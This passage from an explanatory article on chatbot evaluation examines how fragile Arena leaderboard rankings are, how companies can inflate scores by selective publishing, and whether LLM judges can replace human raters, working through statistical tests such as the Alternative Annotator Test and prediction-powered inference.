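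Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles that appear more often, and it has calculated intervals from a formula instead of by resampling. The new weights made the intervals wider. Arena removes some votes before the fit, including those from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Since November 2025, the leaderboard has displayed two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a chatbot's place when all are sorted by score. The rank spread is the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. Arena defines its ends as

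best rank = 1 + number of chatbots whose whole interval lies above this one's

worst rank = 1 + number of other chatbots whose interval ends above the start of this one's

The ten best chatbots in *Arena-Rank*'s example, which uses votes released in July 2025, show how wide the spreads can be. Here are four of them, with spreads calculated from the ten published intervals alone:

| Raw rank | Chatbot | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
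|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| 4 | o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 6–10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first, but o3, ranked fourth, could be anywhere from second to ninth. These ranges are conservative, since the extreme ranks would be right only if every chatbot were at an unfavorable end of its interval. Two chatbots can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap slightly.

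Some newer Arena rankings use votes differently. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also uses signals from users' behavior, such as whether they download the files an AI agent produces. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site added AutoEvals, a separate ranking by reward models trained on its votes.

### How many votes it takes to change the winner

Confidence intervals describe how much scores would vary if a different random sample of people had voted. Another way to test a ranking is to find the smallest number of votes that would change it. To do this, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the model to confirm that the order had changed.

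Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to move first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker chatbot, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. Such upsets are influential because a vote has more effect on the fit when the ranking model gave its result a lower probability. Removing a third vote was enough to change which chatbots were in the top five.

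Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also reversed votes, turning a win for one chatbot into a win for the other. The table gives the number of chosen changes that were enough to replace the leader:

| Data | Comparisons | Reversals | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Removals (Huang and colleagues) |
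|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages), public votes | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| MT-Bench, experts | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 |
| Professional basketball games | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 17 |

Both groups searched with fast approximations, so each number is enough to change the leader but may not be the smallest number that would do so. The two very different figures for WebDev Arena show how far above the minimum such a search can land, although the groups may also have treated ties differently.

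The number of reversals needed to change first place, here three out of 57,477, depends heavily on how close the top two models are. If A beats B in 502 of 1,000 comparisons, three reversals put B ahead. If A wins 600, it takes 101. A lead of 502 to 498 is far too small to establish that A is better, even before any reversals. On Chatbot Arena, the top two were successive versions of the same model, so a near tie is unsurprising.

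When there are many votes, a statistically significant lead can depend on fewer than 1% of them, so percentages make large collections of votes look more fragile. Suppose all 57,477 votes were between two chatbots, and one led by two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would have about 240 votes more than half, and reversing 0.4% of the votes would erase its lead. With 3,355 votes, the share would be 1.7%.

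Expert judges and carefully designed questions may help make MT-Bench more robust, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but its two best chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were also further apart, and it compared only six chatbots of very different quality. When an LLM judged MT-Bench, changing the leader required removing 40 of 2,400 verdicts, or 1.7%. That is closer to the 2.7% for experts than to the 0.003% for public votes on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues found no general difference in robustness between human and LLM judges.

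When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena votes, the ranking barely changed (Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings stayed near 1). Thirty carefully chosen reversals lowered τ to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 chatbots changed order. Careless votes, which are common among public annotators, are therefore a small threat to the ranking as a whole unless they are numerous or lean in one direction.

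Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which a chatbot had to overtake its neighbor by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their order. For 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversals instead of one. By a rough calculation, 12 can be enough only if at least one of the two chatbots had just a few hundred comparisons, whereas the average on this leaderboard was about 1,800. On MT-Bench, swapping second and third place took 7 reversals, and separating their intervals took 33.

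Deliberate changes to the votes are a realistic concern if someone wants to manipulate a leaderboard. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes, added to 1.7 million genuine ones, significantly changed the top ranks. An attacker needs to know which chatbot wrote which answer, and the names are hidden until after the vote. However, Huang and colleagues also cite a study which found that attackers can accurately identify the models from their answers.

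### Choosing the best of several scores

A ranking can also be unfair if some companies choose which of their scores to publish. Singh and colleagues examined data covering two million Chatbot Arena battles and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

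The highest of several scores is usually too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because it is usually one that luck has raised. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores with the same true value is on average about two standard errors above that value, which is about 22 points after 1,000 comparisons per version.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while their detailed account gives about 50 points for 20 versions. In its published reply, Arena objected that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Arena's own analysis put the gain from choosing among 50 versions after 3,000 votes at about 11 points. The standard-error formula gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible for versions of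 equal quality.

An 11-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.6% of comparisons, but in *Arena-Rank*'s example, 11 extra points would move the eighth-place chatbot up to fourth.

To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. With intervals of about ±20, a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary and is not evidence of a faulty method. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving its model.

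The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. This gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so Arena's voters probably did prefer one version. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that wins the votes is also better for users in general. Singh and colleagues fear that companies will instead adapt their models to the leaderboard.

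New votes reduce the inflation. If 3,000 early votes overstate a score by 11 points and 3,000 unbiased votes are added, the error falls to about 5.5 points, and it keeps shrinking with more votes. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every company test several unreleased versions, as far as capacity permits. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish a limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but the policy includes neither measure.

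### Unequal sampling and removed models

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the company Reka. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

Unequal sampling mainly widens the confidence intervals of rarely shown models. It doesn't by itself favor the models that appear most often, because Bradley–Terry accounts for the opponents and Arena reweights the battles. Access to data is a greater concern, because companies receive the questions that visitors ask their models and can train on those questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%.

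They tested the value of such data by training a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. That's fair, but the experiment still makes some advantage likely, because the training data and the site's future questions come from the same visitors.

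The two sides disagree less than it seems about how much of the data open models received. Arena rejected the claim that their share was only 8.8% and put it at 40.9%. The published paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms separately, at 29.7%. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Removing models from the site can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. If visitors' questions change over time, the scores of retired and new models reflect different questions. If too few battles link old and new models, Bradley–Terry can't reliably place them on one scale.

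Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how much one model can affect the ranking of the others by deleting the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with all of its battles, which were 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring a model on Arena is less drastic, because the site keeps the model's past battles in the calculation, according to its August 2025 changelog.

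## When a model's verdicts can replace people's

The usual argument for LLM judges is that people's judgments are the standard for open-ended answers, and a strong model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, so the model can stand in for them. Zheng and colleagues supported this argument in 2023 with agreement rates from MT-Bench of 85% between the model and people and 81% between people. Researchers still rely on it. In November 2026, Perez Tapia and colleagues cited the same result as a sign that LLM judges are a reasonably reliable substitute for people at scale.

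The argument works only if human ratings measure what the evaluator wants to know and if the agreement holds outside MT-Bench. It also depends on the usually unstated assumption that judges with the same rate of agreement with people make equally harmful errors.

### What human ratings measure

Early studies of LLM judges mostly relied on convergent validity, the idea that a new measure is valid if it correlates with one that researchers already trust. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object that the trusted measure may itself not be valid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of generated text, which found that researchers defined the same criteria in different ways or not at all and often gave annotators vague instructions.

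Studies can compare an LLM judge with human annotators who were given different instructions. SummEval's annotators saw five summaries at once and rated fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later studies that compared LLM judges with those ratings, and found that one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, another used its own, and the third gave none. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. A low correlation in such a study may reflect only these differences in instructions.

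More than one rating of the same answer can also be right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced choice the rater picks one option, while in a response set the rater marks every reasonable option. For example, a rater asked whether a remark is toxic could mark both "yes" and "no" if it is toxic in one culture and harmless in another.

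Forcing a choice between two reasonable verdicts can lead an evaluator to pick the less accurate judge. Suppose people rate 100 answers as helpful or not. For 20 of them, they consider both verdicts reasonable but pick "helpful" if they must choose. Judge X is right about all 80 clear answers and picks "not helpful" for the 20 unclear ones. Judge Y is wrong about ten clear answers and picks "helpful" for the unclear ones. With forced choices, X agrees with people on 80 answers and Y on 90, so the evaluator picks Y. If people and judges can mark both verdicts, and both judges do so for the unclear answers, X agrees with people on all 100 and Y still on 90.

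*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In pairwise comparisons, a tie option helps only partly, because a tie can mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the better one depends on the user.

People also do not always prefer the correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that as models' answers become more sophisticated, they need stronger judges, yet most tests of judges still measure agreement with human preference. An LLM judge that always agreed with a casual reader would miss every error the reader missed.

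### Agreement on other tasks

The broadest check of whether agreement carries over to other tasks is JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench despite the name. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, had 11 models repeat human judgments from 20 datasets, usually with the instructions that the original annotators had received. They used Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. Where several people had rated each item, they also calculated how well one person's ratings matched the group's:

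| Dataset | What the judges rated | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| NewsRoom | News summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Topical Chat | Replies in conversations | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat | Replies in conversations | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
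| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did as well as a person on the first three datasets and much worse on the others. Over all datasets, it averaged 0.28 for kappa and 0.50 for Spearman's correlation. Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that models can be reliable judges of some things, such as instruction following and mathematical reasoning, but that evaluators should check them against people on each new task. The results for the two conversation datasets are the most relevant to chatbots but among the least certain, because many of the correlations were not statistically significant.

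Models did worst on safety. On a dataset about medical safety, the six models that followed the answer format most reliably all had kappas of 0.01 or lower. This was partly because models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced invalid responses with random ones. Random responses would pull kappa toward 0, so they can't explain the negative kappas on DICES. Either the models understood the question differently from the annotators, or the labels and verdicts were coded in opposite directions somewhere in the comparison.

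On graded ratings, all the models correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different datasets, so the difference may come from the tasks. When Narayanan compared expert and non-expert panels on the same SummEval summaries, the model's ratings matched the experts' more closely.

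All the models also agreed with people more on human-written texts than on machine-generated ones. This is a poor sign for evaluating chatbots, where every text is machine-generated.

### Errors that repeat

Even if an LLM judge agrees with people as often as another person would, its errors can distort the results more, because the same judge makes them throughout the evaluation, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out.

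Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A chatbot wins about half of its comparisons. With 400 comparisons, chance gives the win rate a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 comparisons 0.5 points. Now suppose each judge, human or model, has a personal leaning that typically shifts this chatbot's win rate by 3 points in one direction or the other:

| Who judges | 400 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
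|---|---|---|
| One model | √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.9 points | √(0.5² + 3²) = 3.0 points |
| 30 people with independent leanings | √(2.5² + 3²/30) = 2.6 points | √(0.5² + 3²/30) = 0.7 points |

More comparisons help the human panel a great deal but the model very little. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise notes, in discussing sample sizes, that disagreement between judges adds error that extra questions cannot reduce. Real people's biases are not independent, since many readers overlook the same false statement in a fluent answer, so a human panel gains less than the table indicates.

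A judge that gives the same verdict every time may look more trustworthy than it is. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high and Qwen's 9.5 points. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so noise in those scores doesn't explain their disagreement with the models. Both models were weak by 2026 standards, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak chatbot.

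Other LLM judges are inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* found that judges' scores varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. An evaluator can reduce this random variation by averaging several runs, but averaging would not have reduced a steady error like LLaMA's 23 points.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how far such errors can distort a ranking. In their most striking case, a judge grades better models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Chatbot A gets those 80 right and five more, and chatbot B gets the 80 right and 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so A matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and B on only 80 + 5 = 85, although B is the better chatbot. If every chatbot is right wherever the judge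 is, the ranking is exactly reversed.

Real results are less extreme. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten best models on the multiple-choice test MMLU against Llama-3-70B's answers, 79% of which were correct. The ranking changed considerably but did not reverse.

They also proved that if a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts match the truth at a rate r, its score for a chatbot can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, one chatbot's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so a lead is certain to be real only if it exceeds 30 points. This is also a worst case, in which all the judge's errors about a chatbot go in the same direction. Dorner and colleagues think this explains why Thakur and colleagues (2024) found that high agreement does not guarantee accurate scores.

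### The case for LLM judges

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted LLM judges too early. They question whether models can represent human judgment, whether models are capable evaluators, and whether they are as scalable and cheap as their users suppose. On capability, they cite evidence that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

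But crowd workers do this too, and SummEval's gave similar scores on every criterion. The best defense of LLM judges is that an evaluator has to compare them with the people available, who are rarely careful experts. Reiter argues on these grounds that models can replace most studies in which crowd workers or students rate texts on a scale. He adds that many of these studies are badly designed or carried out.

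Reiter does not extend this to specialists. He mentions a study in which legal experts marked numerous problems in legal texts written by language models, and doubts that models would have found them. His group also had experts rate the safety of GPT's responses to people struggling with their diets, and could not get models to reproduce those ratings reliably. No judge, human or model, can replace a study of what happens when people use a system. A randomized trial by Reiter's group showed that a system meant to help people stop smoking didn't work, which nobody could have learned by rating its texts.

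*EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business executives' decisions, defends its use of human experts but acknowledges that a different group would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes harder as the original experts stop being available. An LLM judge can grade later chatbots by the same standard, but only if its developer hasn't changed or withdrawn it. Bavaresco and colleagues raise this concern about proprietary models, which is a good reason to use a judge with downloadable weights.

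### The Alternative Annotator Test

If the alternative to an LLM judge is another human annotator, an evaluator can test the two against each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to do this with at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether that person or the model matches the others better. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cai compare pairs of answers, and the evaluator leaves out Ann:

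| Question | Ann | Ben | Cai | Model | Closer to Ben and Cai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | A | Model |
| 2 | A | A | B | B | Equal, one match each |
| 3 | Tie | Tie | Tie | A | Ann |

If the model is closer on 12 of 100 questions, Ann is closer on 18 and they tie on 70, the model is at least as good as Ann on 82% of the questions, and Ann is at least as good as the model on 88%.

Because a model costs much less than a person, the test allows it to be slightly worse. The allowance, ε, is 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained but not experts, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether Ann's lead is significantly smaller than ε:

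t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

d̄ is Ann's lead, 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06, and n is the number of questions. To find s, the evaluator scores each question 1 if Ann is closer, −1 if the model is closer and 0 if they are equal, then takes the standard deviation of the scores, 0.55. If Ann is an expert, the allowance is 0.20 and t = (0.06 − 0.20)/0.055 = −2.6. A t this low has a probability of about 0.006 if her true lead is as large as the allowance, so the model "wins" even though Ann matched her colleagues slightly better. If she were a crowd worker, the allowance would be 0.1, t would be −0.7, and the model would not win.

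The evaluator repeats this for Ben and Cai. Since three tests give three chances of a false win, a correction makes the thresholds stricter. With three annotators, the model wins against the one with the smallest probability if it is at most 0.009, against the two with the smallest if both are at most 0.018, and against all three if all are at most 0.027. If Ben's is 0.015 and Cai's is 0.20, the model wins against Ann and Ben but not against Cai. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, so this one passes.

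Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models from 2024, two of which could not process images. These are the results when the prompt contained no examples:

| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Stars given in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Opinions about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
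| Framing | Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Trained | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | Trained | 2 of 4 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | Trained | 2 of 6 |
| WAX | How two words are related | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract pictures | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support by chatbots | Experts | 2 of 6 |
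| MT-Bench | Conversations with chatbots | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Summaries by programs | Experts | 0 of 6 |

In the last three datasets, people judged the output of models or programs, as they do when evaluating chatbots. Models passed in 2 of 18 cases on these datasets, compared with 23 of 38 on the other seven. These three are also the only datasets with expert annotators, so it is unclear whether models passed less often because of the task or because of the annotators.

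Success could depend on the question even within one dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed when judging color features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

When the prompt included four examples of human ratings, two models passed on SummEval. MT-Bench, the source of the 85% figure, was then the only dataset on which no model had passed. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time and the experts matched each other 66% of the time, which by the usual comparison would make it as good as a person. The test corrects for the fact that a majority is easier to match than one person.

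The MT-Bench sample was small, with about 82 items per expert and usually only one other expert to compare with, so chance may explain some of the failures. Still, GPT-4o was at least as good as an expert on 77% of items, which means the expert was closer on 23%. If GPT-4o had also been closer on 23%, the t statistic would have been about −2.7, low enough for it to win. It won against none of the experts, so it probably agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

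Passing the test shows only that a model agrees with the panel, which may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge scores best on their test by always giving the majority's verdict, so a model loses points when it correctly spots an error that most annotators missed.

### Newer judges

Calderon's test requires annotators who each judge a large share of the items, which rules out sites like Arena, where most visitors vote only a few times. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if they can be 95% confident that

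α_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > α_human

so replacing one rating in three may increase disagreement by at most 10%. On MultiPref, a collection of preferences between chatbot answers, α_human is 0.28, and the mixed panel's alpha may therefore fall to about 0.21. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose to 0.33. With GPT-5.6 Terra it fell to 0.24, and with the small model Llama-3.1-8B it fell to 0.12.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each case, they passed in 95 (47%), but this figure is somewhat flattering because several attempts give a model several chances to pass by luck. These were the results for some of the models, counting a dataset if the model passed with at least one method:

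| Model | Datasets passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 17 |

The task mattered at least as much as the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one about hate speech and one about persuasion. People's agreement with each other did not predict whether a model would pass. On the Loneliness dataset, people agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but alpha fell to 0.57 when the panel was two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only two of the three pairs of raters in that panel include the model, so its agreement with people must have been even lower, at roughly 0.4.

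One dataset's images have known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. No check based on human ratings, including this one, protects against an error that people and models share. The test is also of little use when people barely agree, because even random verdicts can pass if the human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2.

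Two other studies from 2026 show why evaluators should test a judge on their own task. In *L2-Bench*, a test of chatbots' knowledge of language teaching, three models graded answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 875 criteria that people had also graded. DeepSeek V3.2 matched people's grades better than Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did with every version of the prompt. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tried to remove judges' preference for longer text. On SummEval, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction lowered the judge's score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

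### Correcting a model's scores with a human sample

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between people and a model. The model can judge everything while people judge a random sample, which shows how far off the model is on average. If the model judges N answers and people also check n others, the corrected estimate is

estimate = (model's average on the N answers) + (people's average − model's average on the n checked answers)

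This method is called prediction-powered inference. In an invented example, a model judges 10,000 answers by one chatbot and accepts 70% of them. People and the model both judge another 400:

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 240 | 48 | 288 |
| Model rejects | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 400 |

People accept 63% of the 400 answers and the model accepts 72%, so the model's rate is 9 points too high. The corrected estimate is 70% − 9% = 61%. Its standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for the human sample alone. Without the model, people would have to judge about 620 answers to reach the same precision.

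The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average of 63%. The best weights here are about 0.7 and 0.3, which give 61.6% and the precision of about 710 human judgments. If the evaluator knows the best weights, this method is never less precise than the human sample alone.

However many answers the model judges, the gain has a limit. If ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's, the method is worth at most

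1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human judgments. The model in the example agrees with people 85% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.46, so the limit is 1.8. Even a million model verdicts could not make the 400 human judgments worth more than about 740.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method does better when verdicts are simply right or wrong and the sample is random. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the human work. This is usually the case for a new chatbot that may be better than any available judge.

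In experiments on MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as a judge was worth less than doubling the number of human judgments for all six chatbots. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot could be worth up to four times as many human judgments.

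Halving the amount of human grading is useful but far from replacing people. The annotators of LLMEval-1 would still have had to grade about half of their 5,436 answers. People also need to grade a separate sample of answers from every chatbot, because the judge may overrate some chatbots more than others.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. A simple version takes the formula for reported accuracy, f + a(1 − f − m), and solves it for the true value a. In the example, the model accepts 48 of the 148 answers that people reject, so f is 0.324, and it rejects 12 of the 252 that people accept, so m is 0.048. The reported 70% then gives a true value of (0.70 − 0.324)/(1 − 0.324 − 0.048) = 60%, close to the 61% from the other method.

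All these corrections depend on the human sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that if the sample is too small for the usual confidence intervals to be reliable, the corrected results are unreliable too. The correction also moves the model's average toward the opinions of the people in the sample. If crowd workers overlook factual errors, correcting an LLM judge with their verdicts will make it overlook them as well. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that distortions from forced choices can carry over into the corrected estimate.

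### Automatic rankings and Arena's ranking

Many developers skip the human sample and rely on automatic benchmarks, in which an LLM judge compares chatbots on a fixed set of questions. The main evidence for these benchmarks is that their rankings resemble Arena's. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, reach a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with Arena's rankings.

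A benchmark can have a correlation that high and still seriously misrank the best chatbots. If it ranked 20 chatbots as Arena does, except with the top six in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.95.

Gao and colleagues tested how well benchmarks rank closely matched chatbots by calculating Kendall's τ only for pairs with similar Arena scores. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, so that voters had clearly ranked one chatbot in each remaining pair above the other. Agreement with Arena fell sharply as the chatbots' scores got closer. Automatic benchmarks are therefore least reliable for comparing versions of the same model during development, which is a common use of them.

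Gao and colleagues also varied the parts of a benchmark one at a time. Arena-Hard's questions, which its developers selected from real users' prompts, always gave rankings closer to Arena's than AlpacaEval's questions did. With the same number of requests to the judge, strong judges did slightly better when they scored answers separately, and weaker judges did considerably better when they compared pairs. Asking judges only which answer was better nearly always worked better than asking them to rate how much better it was on a five-point scale. Bradley–Terry and the plain share of wins gave mostly the same rankings.

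With the right setup, a freely available judge came close to the best proprietary ones. When Llama-3.1-70B compared pairs of answers to Arena-Hard's questions, its correlation with Arena was 0.93, about as high as that of the standard version of AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge. But a judge's accuracy on single pairs did not always predict the quality of its ranking. An evaluator who wants a ranking therefore has to test the judge on rankings, using chatbots that are as close in quality as those it will compare.
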